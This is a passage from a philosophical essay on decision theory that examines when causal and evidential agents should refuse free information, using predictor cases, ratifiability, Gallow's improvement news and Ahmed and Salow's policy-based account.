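Adding a side bet reverses the recommendation. Suppose that after the agent has chosen, but before it learns what was in the opaque box, someone will offer it a bet that wins $100 if the box was empty and loses $5,000 if it was full. The predictor is right 99% of the time, as before. An agent that takes both boxes will then have a credence of 0.99 that the opaque box was empty, so it will value the bet at 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $5,000 = $49 and accept. An agent that takes only the opaque box will be almost sure that the box was full, and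 will decline.

Now consider a causal agent that hasn't yet chosen and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. By its present credences, the side bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $5,000 = −$2,450. So:

U(one-boxing) = $500,000

U(two-boxing) = $501,000 − $2,450 = $498,550

The agent takes one box, giving up the extra $1,000, to stop itself from making the bet. It would prefer to take both boxes and decline the bet, for an expected $501,000, but it predicts that it wouldn't decline. Unlike an evidential agent, it doesn't treat one-boxing as a sign of the million.

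This works only if the agent's credence that the box is full is above about 0.22. An agent already sure it would take both boxes would have a credence of about 0.01, so it would consider the side bet good and take both. Causal decision theory can therefore favor one-boxing, as Maher claims, but in this example the recommendation depends on the agent's credence when it starts deliberating.

### Rain

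In the coin bet with a predictor, the two theories give opposite advice about looking. Schwarz describes a case, which he calls Rain, where both advise against it. An agent will take either a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to whether the agent would look:

| | Predicted to look | Predicted not to look |
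|---|---|---|
| Black box | $1 | $0 |
| White box | $0 | $2 |

The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 by its present credences. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to look, and will take the black box, which is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 by its present credences. A causal agent therefore prefers not to look, and would pay up to $0.50 to avoid looking.

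Schwarz analyzes the case only under causal decision theory, but with these payoffs an evidential agent would also refuse to look. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time. Not looking and taking the white box is worth 0.95 × $2 = $1.90, while looking and taking the black box is worth 0.95 × $1 = $0.95. The evidential agent agrees that the black box would be the better choice after looking, but it avoids looking because looking is a sign that there is only $1 to win.

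An evidential agent refuses to look if the predictor is right more than half the time, while a causal agent refuses only if it is right more than 2/3 of the time. Otherwise, the causal agent would take the white box even after looking, so looking would make no difference.

Schwarz classes Rain as a failure of his answer condition. As with the coin test, the condition fails only for the fuller answers, such as "it is raining, and I looked", and only the "I looked" part is relevant to the boxes.

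This makes Rain a rather weak objection to the idea that information is valuable. The weather is irrelevant to the agent's choice, and the predictor could just as well have tried to predict whether the agent would whistle. Both agents would then have had the same reasons not to whistle. The coin bet is more serious because the test result bears directly on the bet. The result would be worth 0.3 to an agent that could use it without also taking account of having asked for it.

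Causal agents can also seek information for the odd reason that doing so will stop them from betting. In one version of the coin bet, the coin tends to show heads for an agent that won't ask for the test and tails for one that will, with 90% accuracy. An evidential agent refuses that test. Suppose a causal agent is undecided about asking, so its credence in heads is 0.5. If it doesn't ask, its credence in heads will rise to 0.9 and it will bet, which is worth −0.5 by its present credences. If it asks, it will decline the bet after either result, which is worth 0. The causal agent therefore asks, and would pay up to 0.5 for the test even though it will ignore the result.

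### Middle Knowledge

A causal agent may refuse free information even when looking gives no evidence about the state. In Schwarz's Middle Knowledge case, an agent again chooses between a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if it had no evidence in favor of either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone else saw where the dollar went, without the psychologist knowing, and offers the agent a note that names a color. The agent is 90% confident that the note is right.

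The agent doesn't know which box it would take without the note, and thinks the two equally likely. A causal agent can treat its own inclination, which settles where the dollar is, as part of the state:

| | Inclined to take black, dollar in black | Inclined to take white, dollar in white | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the black box | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Take the white box | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
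| Read the note and follow it | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Choose without reading the note | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The last row is worth twice as much as either box. An agent that chooses without reading the note will follow its inclination, which leads it to the dollar in both states. In Good's proof, the value of choosing now is the value of the best single act, which is $0.50 here, so by that measure the agent should read the note. But the causal agent should refuse, because reading would lower its expected payoff from $1 to $0.90.

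An evidential agent also refuses to read the note. For this agent, taking a box without reading the note is conclusive evidence that the dollar is in that box, so each uninformed choice is worth $1. The theorem fails for a different reason than it does for the causal agent. The evidential agent's credence about where the dollar is depends on which box it takes.

Either agent will refuse the note even if the psychologist is imperfect, as long as the psychologist is more accurate than the note, which here is right 90% of the time.

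The main cases so far, including the peek in Newcomb's problem, are as follows:

| Case | What is correlated with the state | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peek in Newcomb's problem | The final choice of boxes | Indifferent | Refuses |
| Coin bet, heads for agents that ask (95%) | Looking | Refuses | Looks |
| Finkelstein's experiment (90%) | Looking | Refuses | Looks |
| Coin bet, heads for agents that don't ask (90%) | Looking | Looks | Refuses |
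| Rain (95%) | Looking | Refuses | Refuses |
| Middle Knowledge | The choice made without the note | Refuses | Refuses |

The causal agents in the four middle rows start out undecided about looking.

### Is this information really free?

Defending Good's theorem by saying that information isn't free if it will lead the agent to make a bad bet risks making the theorem trivial. Ahmed and Salow allow "free" to exclude anything the agent regards as a cost, and a causal agent in the coin bet might well regard its later bet as a cost of asking. But if we count every foreseeable bad choice as a cost, the theorem is reduced to the claim that looking does no harm when it leads to no bad choices, whereas it was meant to be about agents that choose well by their own theory.

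We therefore need a way to test whether information is free without relying on what the agent will do with it. The coin test meets Ahmed and Salow's other requirements and Skyrms's utility condition, because asking takes no money or time, doesn't affect the coin and doesn't change what the bet pays.

The objection is stronger in Middle Knowledge. An agent that reads the note gives up the chance to choose without it, and that uninformed choice is better evidence of where the dollar is than the note. Ahmed and Salow exclude information that has an opportunity cost, and the note seems to have one. If the agent could first find out which box it was inclined to take, it would know where the dollar was and could then read the note without loss.

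The objection also has a better version for the coin bet. Suppose the agent overheard the test result before it could ask, and that this told it nothing about what the predictor had expected. The result would then be worth 0.3, as in the original coin bet. So the causal agent wants to avoid having its later self hear a "no" while knowing that it asked, but it doesn't object to the result itself.

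This is a fair description of the case, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to ordinary agents, who normally know whether they have looked. An agent that refuses the test also learns something about the coin, because its refusal is a strong sign of tails. The agent is therefore choosing between learning that it asked and got a yes or a no, and learning that it didn't ask. Good's proof compares learning an answer with learning nothing, so it doesn't show which the agent should prefer.

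## Counting what the choice itself reveals

An agent can learn something from its choice before it has finished making it. Take the coin bet with the predictor who is 95% accurate and who left heads showing for an agent that would ask for the test. If the agent has credence a that it will ask, its credence in heads is 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a), or 0.05 + 0.9a. It knows that if it asks, it will bet whatever the test says. A causal agent therefore values asking at:

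U(L) = (0.05 + 0.9a) × 1 + (0.95 − 0.9a) × (−2) = 2.7a − 1.85

An undecided agent, with a at 0.5, values asking at −0.5 and starts to lean against it. As a falls, the agent's credence in heads falls too, and it values asking even less. It ends up sure that it won't ask, and by then it values asking at −1.85. An agent that starts with a above about 0.69 instead ends up sure that it will ask, and values asking at 0.85.

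The agent gets this information just by noticing which way it is leaning, so Skyrms treats deliberation as a source of free information and asks whether an agent should use it. The question had come up because defenders of both theories wanted to add a stability requirement, under which an agent should settle on an act only if it still looks best when the agent takes into account that it is about to perform that act. Jeffrey and Eells explored this idea for evidential decision theory, and William Harper proposed it for causal decision theory in response to problems raised by Reed Richter.

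According to Skyrms, the stability requirement is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility in evidential decision theory. An evidential agent in Newcomb's problem may expect to lose by recalculating, just as it expects to lose by looking in the box. If so, it maximizes expected utility by giving up stability.

Skyrms argues that in causal decision theory, by contrast, the requirement almost follows from maximizing expected utility. By Good's theorem, a causal agent should use the free information that its deliberation produces. If an act looks worse the closer the agent comes to choosing it, an agent that keeps using this information will turn away before choosing it. Like the theorem, the argument needs the extra premise that deliberating further is not a sign of the state.

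### Deliberation that never ends

Skyrms says "almost" partly because thinking takes effort, but also because an agent that keeps updating might never choose. Suppose that an agent may take one of two opaque boxes, A and B. A mean demon has predicted which box it will take and put money in the other one. She put $1,000 in box A if she expected the agent to take box B, and $1,100 in box B if she expected it to take box A. If she is right 90% of the time in either case, a causal agent values the boxes as follows:

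| Credence that it will take box A | Value of box A | Value of box B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 | $110 |
| 0.47 | $524 | $524 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $550 |
| 1 | $100 | $990 |

An undecided agent leans towards box B, but as it becomes more confident that it will take box B, box A looks better. The agent may swing back and forth, or settle at a credence of about 0.47. Richter took this to show that something is wrong with causal decision theory. Harper and Richard Sharvy replied that the agent could randomize between the boxes. Richter answered that randomizing might carry a penalty; as Skyrms tells it, the demon boils anyone she catches doing it.

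Skyrms attributes the problem to a misuse of Good's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent will still have the same options afterwards, but an agent that may deliberate forever might end up taking neither box. Given the undecided agent's credences, choosing box B at once has an expected value of $550. A 10% chance of never choosing therefore costs the agent $55 in expectation, which it should weigh against the expected gain from thinking further.

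Even if each piece of free information is worth having, it may not be worth collecting all of them before acting. If more free information were always available and the agent could always delay its choice a little longer, an agent that waited to collect it all would never act.

Skyrms concludes that we have to evaluate a way of deliberating as a whole. Good's theorem applies to it if the expected loss from failing to decide is zero and the process meets condition M. A time limit can prevent deadlock if an agent that is still undecided when time runs out randomizes according to its current leanings, though this doesn't help against the demon. Condition M requires the agent to expect each act's value to stay the same on average, which rules out ways of deliberating designed to produce good news.

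The condition also restricts how fast an agent can make up its mind. An agent that expects it may change its mind can't now be certain what it will do. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." So the agent should move only part of the way towards whichever box looks better, rather than jump from certainty that it will take box B to certainty that it will take box A.

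So if the undecided agent in the coin bet can work out that its theory will lead it to refuse the test, it should already be almost sure that it will refuse. Its credence in heads should then be close to 0.05, and it should value asking at close to −1.85. An even credence in asking and not asking makes sense only for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what its theory recommends.

### Ratifiable options

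An agent can ask in advance how each option would look once chosen, instead of waiting for its deliberation to settle. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow argues that when a causal agent makes a choice and then wants to reverse it, the agent could have known beforehand that choosing that option would be evidence against the option. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should take such information into account before it makes a recommendation.

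Let U(B|A) be the causal value of option B on the supposition that the agent chooses option A:

U(B|A) = Σ c(K|A) · V(B and K)

Let U(B|A) be the expected utility of option B, calculated with probabilities conditional on the agent's choosing A. Option A is causally ratifiable if no alternative beats it on the supposition that the agent chooses it, that is, if U(A|A) is at least U(B|A) for every alternative B. The simplest way to add this idea to causal decision theory is to forbid options that aren't ratifiable, a rule that Dziurosz-Serafinowicz calls "principled ratificationism".

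U(A|A) equals V(A), so the rule uses some of the same numbers as an evidential agent. But an evidential agent compares U(A|A) with U(B|B), which evaluates each option on a different supposition, while the rule compares both options on the same supposition. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent supposes that it takes one box, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $991,000. If it supposes that it takes both boxes, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Two-boxing is worth more on either supposition, so only two-boxing is ratifiable, and the rule recommends it, as causal decision theory does.

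We can also recover the ordinary causal value of an option from these figures:

U(A) = c(A) · U(A|A) + c(B) · U(A|B)

This holds when A and B are the only options. A causal agent averages over the two suppositions, weighting each by its credence, whereas the rule evaluates each option supposing that the agent chooses it.

### Why looking is always ratifiable

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz uses the rule to deal with the cases in which Maher found that a causal agent may refuse free evidence. The theorem is that when an agent chooses between looking and not looking:

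U(L|L) ≥ U(N|L)

So if the agent supposes that it looks, it can't also think that it would have done better not to.

The agent must meet condition M, know afterwards whether it looked, and correctly predict that it will then choose the act with the highest causal expected utility. Looking must not change the value of any final act in any state, and the final acts must not be evidence about the state. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also assumes that looking is evidence about the state and that not looking isn't.

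For the proof, let B now be the act that the agent would choose if it didn't look. On the supposition that the agent looks, B is worth:

U(N|L) = Σ_K c(K|L) · V(B and K)

If the agent looks, it will get exactly one answer, so we can divide its credence in each state among the answers: c(K|L) = Σ_e c(e|L) · c(K|L and e). This gives:

U(N|L) = Σ_e c(e|L) · Σ_K c(K|L and e) · V(B and K)

An agent that looks will choose the best act by the credences it has after each answer:

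U(L|L) = Σ_e c(e|L) · max_A Σ_K c(K|L and e) · V(A and K)

B is one of the acts on the menu, so after any answer the best act is worth at least as much as B. Averaging over the answers gives the theorem. (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's proof uses the agent's possible later credences in place of the answers, so it also covers glimpses and half-heard remarks.)

This is Good's argument with every credence conditional on looking. In the coin bet, the earlier self now supposes that it has asked, so its credences match the later self's on average, and the two no longer disagree about what to do after a "no".

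### An assumption that can't hold

The assumption that looking is evidence about the state conflicts with the assumption that not looking isn't. If these are the only two options, the agent's credence in any state is an average of its credences given each:

c(K) = c(L) · c(K|L) + c(N) · c(K|N)

If not looking is no evidence about the state, then looking is no evidence either, provided the agent gives looking positive credence. Since L and N are the only options, c(K) = c(L) · c(K|L) + c(N) · c(K|N). If c(K|N) = c(K), subtracting c(N) · c(K) from both sides leaves c(L) · c(K) = c(L) · c(K|L), because c(L) and c(N) add up to 1. Dividing by c(L) gives c(K|L) = c(K). With a third option, looking could be evidence even if not looking wasn't, but the theorem is about a choice between two.

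The theorem doesn't need the faulty assumption. If not looking is evidence about the state, an agent that doesn't look chooses B using the credences c(K|N) instead of c(K). This may change which act B is, but the proof requires only that B is an available act, so the rest of the proof still holds.

The mistake matters more for the claim that not looking can fail to be ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz supports this claim with the first version of Finkelstein's experiment, in which deciding to look raises the participant's credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.6. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves the credence at 0.5 on the supposition that the participant doesn't look. Looking is then worth about 0.08, more than staying ignorant, so not looking comes out as non-ratifiable.

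But the participant starts out equally likely to look or not, so the credence in heads, given not looking, must be 0.4. With the chances of seeing heads in the white box unchanged, looking is worth 0.4 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/4 × (−2), or about −0.03. Not looking is ratifiable after all, so the example doesn't establish the claim.

### The coin bet again

The claim itself is correct, and the coin bet with a predictor can replace the faulty example. An agent that doesn't ask for the test will decline the bet, which is worth 0 on either supposition. We therefore need only the value of asking:

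| Predictor's accuracy | Value of asking, supposing the agent asks | Value of asking, supposing it doesn't | What is ratifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Only asking |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.05 | Only asking |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0 | Both |
| 95% | 0.85 | −1.85 | Both |

When the predictor is 60% accurate, an agent that has decided not to ask has a credence of 0.4 in heads. If it asked, it would bet only after a "yes", so asking is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−2) = 0.20. Asking would be better, so the rule forbids not asking. This remains true until the predictor's accuracy reaches 80%.

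At 95%, an agent that has decided not to ask is almost sure that the coin shows tails. It knows that if it asked, it would bet on heads whatever the test result, and it expects −1.85 from that, so it is content not to ask. An agent that has decided to ask expects 0.85 from asking and 0 from not asking, so it is content too, and the rule permits either choice.

The rule is so permissive here that it would allow the agent to ask even if the test cost up to 0.85, and to refuse even if someone offered it up to 1.85 to take the test.

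Dziurosz-Serafinowicz concludes that looking is always rationally permissible according to principled ratificationism. This goes slightly beyond the rule, which forbids unratifiable options without permitting every ratifiable one. An agent may need a further principle to decide between two ratifiable options. Skyrms cites Harper's proposal to choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility at the start of deliberation. At 95%, an undecided causal agent values asking at −0.5 and not asking at 0, so it should refuse the test under Harper's principle, as it should under ordinary causal decision theory.

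The theorem therefore removes one objection to looking but doesn't give the agent a reason to look. It guarantees that an agent that looks won't think, at that point, that it should have gone ahead without looking. Good's theorem was supposed to give the agent, before it chooses, a reason to look. The rule does this only when not looking is not ratifiable.

### When looking is not ratifiable

If the final act is itself evidence about the state, looking can fail to be ratifiable. In Middle Knowledge, the box that the agent takes without help is a sure sign of where the psychologist put the dollar. Reading the note, which is right 90% of the time, is no such sign, so the values are the same on either supposition:

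U(L|L) = U(L|N) = $0.90

U(N|L) = U(N|N) = $1

If the agent supposes that it reads the note, it still thinks it would have done better not to. The rule therefore permits only choosing without reading the note.

The proof fails in this case because it treats B as a single act that the agent would perform in every state, but without the information the agent would choose whichever box holds the dollar. Schwarz found the same gap in Good's own proof.

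The evidence that the final act provides does no harm if the agent will do the same thing in every state. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows the rule takes both boxes whether or not it has looked in the opaque one. Looking and not looking therefore have the same value on either supposition, so both are ratifiable.

A defender of the theorem might object to treating "choose without reading the note" as an option, since the agent must take one box or the other. Reading the note beats "take the black box without reading" and "take the white box without reading", which are worth $0.50 each, so reading would be ratifiable if these were the only alternatives.

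Another version of the case, in Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, makes this reply look unattractive. An agent can go through a left door and take $7, or go through a right door and choose between a black and a white box. A psychologist who knows which box the agent would take has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent doesn't know which box it would take. Going right and taking a specific box, black or white, is therefore worth $5 in expectation, so going left for $7 looks like the best specific plan. But if the agent simply went right, it would almost certainly get $10.

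An agent at the doors can decide where to go before deciding which box it would take. Similarly, an agent offered a note can decline to read it before settling on a color. We should count the unspecific option because the agent can actually choose it. Once we do, the theorem needs its assumption about the final acts.

### When nothing is ratifiable

The rule's best-known difficulty is that it sometimes forbids everything. Both of the demon's boxes fail the test, because the agent would prefer box B if it had chosen box A, and box A if it had chosen box B. Gallow discusses a case, Death in Damascus, in which one option nevertheless seems clearly better. The agent must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted it would go. He tends to guess Damascus, so he is right about 90% of those who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Surviving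 is worth 10 and dying is worth 0:

| | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing the agent goes to Aleppo | 4 | 6 |
| Supposing the agent goes to Damascus | 9 | 1 |

Whichever city the agent chooses, it will wish it had chosen the other, so the rule permits neither. But an agent that goes to Aleppo has a 40% chance of surviving, compared with 10% in Damascus, so it would be odd to call the two choices equally irrational.

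Such dilemmas also make it harder to value information, because the agent has to predict its final act to work out what looking is worth. If its final choice is a case like Death in Damascus, the rule permits no act it could predict. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz avoids this problem by assuming that the final acts aren't evidence about the state, which guarantees that at least one of them is ratifiable.

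In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz accepts that a causal agent should choose only ratifiable acts and suggests that if there are none, it should be in a stable state of indecision, in which no act looks better to it than staying undecided. In Death in Damascus, an agent that is 80% confident of going to Aleppo finds the two cities equally attractive, because each is then worth 5. This is a reasonable answer if the agent can remain undecided and its indecision will eventually lead it to one city or the other. It doesn't help an agent that gets nothing unless it decides.

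Even when the rule does permit something, it may be a poor option. Skyrms describes three shells and a very good predictor, who has put money under them as follows:

| | Under shell one | Under shell two | Under shell three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shell one | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Predicted shell two | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Predicted shell three | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. An agent that chose shell two would wish it had chosen shell three, and vice versa. Only shell one is ratifiable, so an agent following the rule settles for ten cents, although it would get $10 from shell two or $20 from shell three. An agent that starts divided between shells two and three would value shell two at about $105 and shell three at about $60. Skyrms uses the case to show that Good's theorem doesn't justify a policy of seeking ratifiable options, because moving to the only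 ratifiable option here is worse than acting at once.

Gallow avoids these results by measuring how much better or worse an option would do than the alternative, on the supposition that the agent chooses it, instead of asking only whether it is ratifiable. For an option A and an alternative B, this is U(A|A) − U(B|A), which Gallow calls the "improvement news" that A gives. With two options, the agent should choose the one that gives the better news. In Death in Damascus, the improvement news is 4 − 6 = −2 for Aleppo and 1 − 9 = −8 for Damascus, so the agent should go to Aleppo.

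With three or more options, comparing them in pairs can produce a cycle, in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. Gallow takes the comparisons in order of margin, largest first, and drops any that would complete a cycle. The theory therefore ranks the options even when none is ratifiable. In the three-shell case, it ranks shell two first, shell three second and the ratifiable shell one last.

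Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves for future work whether graded theories like this one also permit looking in every case. The coin bet shows that Gallow's doesn't. With a predictor who is 95% accurate, asking for the test gives improvement news of 0.85 − 0 = 0.85, while not asking gives 0 − (−1.85) = 1.85. Both options are ratifiable, but not asking beats its alternative by more, so the agent should refuse the test under Gallow's theory.

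When there are two options, Gallow's comparison always favors the one that a causal agent would favor if it had a credence of 0.5 in choosing each. An agent that follows Gallow's theory will therefore refuse the test whenever the predictor is more than 90% accurate, even if the agent initially leaned towards asking.

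## Fixing in advance how to act on the answer

In the coin bet with an accurate predictor, a causal agent avoids the test because it expects to bet even after a "no". An evidential agent avoids looking in the opaque box because it expects to take both boxes afterwards. Neither would have this reason to refuse the information if it could commit in advance to what it will do after each answer.

Ahmed and Salow point out that looking before a choice usually combines learning an answer with making one's act depend on it. They argue that only the second is always a good idea. An agent can do it without learning the answer. For example, if a computer can read the result of the coin test and place the bet, the agent can program it to bet after a "yes" and decline after a "no".

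A rule of this kind, which assigns an act to each possible answer, is a policy. The plain coin bet has two acts and two answers, so it has four policies:

| Policy | Value from "yes" | Value from "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 0.30 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Bet only after "yes" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bet only after "no" | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed and Salow's principle, Conditionality, is that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. Constant policies, such as "always decline", count as a limiting case of dependence.

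For the proof, let W measure how good the agent thinks an option is, by whatever standard it uses. For each act A there is a constant policy that assigns A to every answer. This policy has the same outcome as A in every possible case, so it has the same value, W(A). The policies therefore include an equivalent of every act on the menu, and the best policy must be at least as good as the best act:

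max_f W(f) ≥ max_A W(A)

Here f ranges over the policies. The proof does not use credences or expected utility. It assumes only that the agent's preferences are consistent enough for numbers to represent them, which rules out, for example, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

The answers have to form a partition, because otherwise a policy might give two conflicting instructions or none. Someone who resolves to buy a car if it is Japanese, and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive, can't carry out the resolution when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser. The resolution also doesn't cover a Citroën 2CV.

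Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further claims, which Ahmed and Salow call Questions and Equivalence. Questions is the claim that every observation gives the complete answer to some question the agent could have specified beforehand. Equivalence is that learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same result as choosing the best policy at the start. Ahmed and Salow describe one counterexample to each.

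### The unmarked clock

The first counterexample adapts a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, which we number 0 to 59. An agent who glances at the clock can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. The agent can't tell exactly what it has learned, because if it could, it could work out the hand's exact position.

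The agent may buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, a bet that pays $1 if it is even, or neither. Each bet costs 60 cents. Before looking, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each, so it values either bet at −10 cents and buys neither. If it looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so its credence in "even" rises to 2/3. It then values the bet on "even" at about 7 cents, buys it, and loses 60 cents because 53 is odd. The agent buys the losing bet at every position, as in Pettigrew's ring of four worlds. It can foresee this sure loss, so it should refuse to look.

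Causal and evidential agents agree about this case. Neither looking nor betting is evidence of where the hand points, so V and U are equal.

An agent that notices it is about to bet on "even" might infer that the number is odd. To block this inference, Ahmed and Salow give a variant in which the agent sees the clock for slightly longer when the number is odd. The extra time lets the agent read the exact position, but is too short for it to notice. After the agent looks, its credence in "odd" will be 1 if the number is odd and 2/3 if it is even. It will bet on "odd" in either case, so it can't learn anything from its own inclination. Looking is still a mistake, because it leads to equal chances of gaining 40 cents and losing 60.

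A glance might also leave the agent most confident in the true position. With a credence of 0.8 there and 0.1 in each neighbor, the agent would buy the winning bet. But whenever its credence in each neighbor is above 0.25, there is some price at which looking would lead it to buy the losing bet. For instance, if its credence in each neighbor is 0.3, its credence in the wrong answer is 0.6. At 55 cents a bet, the agent would buy nothing before looking and the losing bet afterwards.

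Someone who thinks that agents can always tell what their evidence is will reject the whole description. Ahmed and Salow accept that this is open to dispute. They reply that "look before you leap" was supposed to be obvious, and it isn't if it depends on a contested view of perception.

The clock case does not undermine Conditionality. The things that the agent might learn overlap, so they aren't the complete answers to any one question, and Questions fails. We can still ask what a look would teach the agent, and this question has 60 answers, one for each position. The best policy is to bet on "odd" if the middle position is odd and on "even" if it is even, which always gains 40 cents. An agent that looks and then follows its credences bets the opposite way, which is worse than even the constant policy of buying nothing.

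### The Allais preferences

In the second counterexample, the agent learns the true member of a partition but does not maximize expected utility. Someone will draw a number from 1 to 100 at random. The agent chooses between G1 and G2 on one occasion and between G3 and G4 on another, with payoffs in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| G2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
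| G3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| G4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer G1 to G2, but prefer G4, which pays a certain million, to G3. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the two choices differ only in what the gambles pay on numbers above 11, and within each choice both gambles pay the same there.

Suppose the agent can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two gambles on offer pay the same, so the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, G1 is equivalent to G3, and G2 to G4. Suppose that in this second case the agent would take a 10/11 chance of 5 million over a certain million. If it is offered G3 and G4, looking would then lead it to the payoffs of G3. Before looking, it prefers G4, so it should choose G4 without looking. If it would take the certain million instead, the same problem arises with G1 and G2.

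Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, works through a similar case with Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which permits such preferences. In this theory, a gamble's value is its worst payoff plus each step up from there, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Ye's risk-averse agent squares the probability. A cautious lottery pays 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a bold one pays −1, 4 or 0 in the same three cases. The agent values them at:

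Cautious: 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² = 0.28

Bold: −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14

If the agent learns that the third case is false, it values the cautious lottery at 1.11 and the bold one at 1.22, so it switches to the bold one. If it learns that the third case is true, both lotteries pay 0. Looking therefore amounts to choosing the bold lottery, which the agent now values half as much as the cautious one.

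Conditionality also holds in the choice between G3 and G4. The agent could adopt the policy of taking G4 whatever the answer is, and would be no worse off than if it had simply taken G4. But Equivalence fails, because an agent that looks first will depart from this policy.

A bookmaker could charge such an agent a dollar to let it choose without the information, and many philosophers take this to show that the agent's preferences are irrational. Ahmed and Salow mention several replies without endorsing them. One is that the agent doesn't waste the dollar, because getting G4 for free was never a real possibility if it had to choose after looking.

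Agents that maximize V or U can't have the Allais preferences, because both quantities are expected utilities. The case therefore limits Good's theorem only for people who think evidential and causal decision theory are both too strict about risk.

### What control over the later choice is worth

The peek in Newcomb's problem and the coin bet with a 95% accurate predictor also violate Equivalence, although the agents maximize expected utility. In each case, the agent would later depart from the policy that looked best at the start.

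Suppose an evidential agent can commit itself to taking only the opaque box, whatever it sees inside. If the predictor is as accurate about this commitment as about ordinary one-boxing, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it looks. It expects the same amount if it refuses to look, so it would no longer pay to avoid looking. It wouldn't pay to look either, because what it sees won't change its choice.

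We have to leave aside policies that depend on what is in the opaque box, because no predictor could be exactly 99% accurate about them. If an agent would take both boxes when the opaque one is full and only the opaque one when it is empty, every prediction would be false. Under the reverse policy, every prediction would be true.

In the coin bet, a causal agent that can commit in advance to how it will act on the answer has a reason to see the test result. An undecided agent values the policy "bet only after 'yes'" at 0.3, as in the plain version, so it would pay for the test, whereas without commitment it would pay to avoid it.

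Good's proof helps to explain Maher's result that a causal agent in control of its later choices never has reason to refuse a free observation. In that proof, g(A, e) was the part of an act's expected utility that comes from the cases where e is true. If the result of the look depends only on the state, the causal value of looking and following policy f is:

U(L and f) = Σ_e Σ_K c(K and e) · V(f(e) and K) = Σ_e g(f(e), e)

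The best policy picks the largest g for each answer, which gives Good's figure for the value of looking. The credences c(K|L), which caused the problem earlier, no longer appear. The agent chooses the whole policy now, using its present credences, so it doesn't matter that its later self would have used different ones.

This holds however confident the agent is that it will ask. Let h be its credence in heads, which rises with that confidence. Betting only after "yes" is worth h − 0.2, always betting is worth 3h − 2, and always declining is worth 0. An agent that doesn't ask can choose only between the last two. So asking is never worse, and it is strictly better when h is between 0.2 and 0.9.

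Middle Knowledge is still an exception, because choosing without the note is worth more than either any single act or the best policy for using the note. An agent could read the note safely only if it could bind itself to take whichever box it would have taken without reading it. This would be a version of the unspecific plan in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, and the agent may be unable to carry it out after reading the note.

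Evidential decision theory has no matching guarantee. Committing in advance removes an evidential agent's objection to looking when the later act is the bad sign, as with the peek, but not when looking is itself the bad sign. In Rain, and in the version of the coin bet that favors agents who don't ask, the agent's best policy after looking is what it would have done anyway, so it still refuses the information.

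| Case | Causal agent in control | Evidential agent in control |
|---|---|---|
| Peek in Newcomb's problem | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Coin bet, heads for agents that ask (95%) | Looks | Looks |
| Finkelstein's experiment (90%) | Looks | Looks |
| Coin bet, heads for agents that don't ask (90%) | Looks | Refuses |
| Rain (95%) | Indifferent | Refuses |
| Middle Knowledge | Refuses | Refuses |

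As before, the causal agents in the four middle rows start out undecided about looking.

### More informative tests

Ye builds a more general principle on the same idea. An agent that is certain to follow the policy it now thinks best should prefer a more informative free experiment to a less informative one. Deciding at once counts as the least informative experiment, so the principle covers whether to gather information at all as well as which experiment to run.

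Ye counts one experiment as more informative than another if the agent could imitate the second by running the first and adding noise that doesn't depend on the state, but couldn't imitate the first by running the second. Suppose one weather forecast is 90% reliable and another is 80% reliable, in rain and dry weather alike. Someone who follows the 80% forecast will carry an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Someone with the 90% forecast can match this by carrying an umbrella 7/8 of the time when it predicts rain and 1/8 of the time when it doesn't, which comes to 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of rainy days. Someone with only the 80% forecast can't match a person who follows the 90% one.

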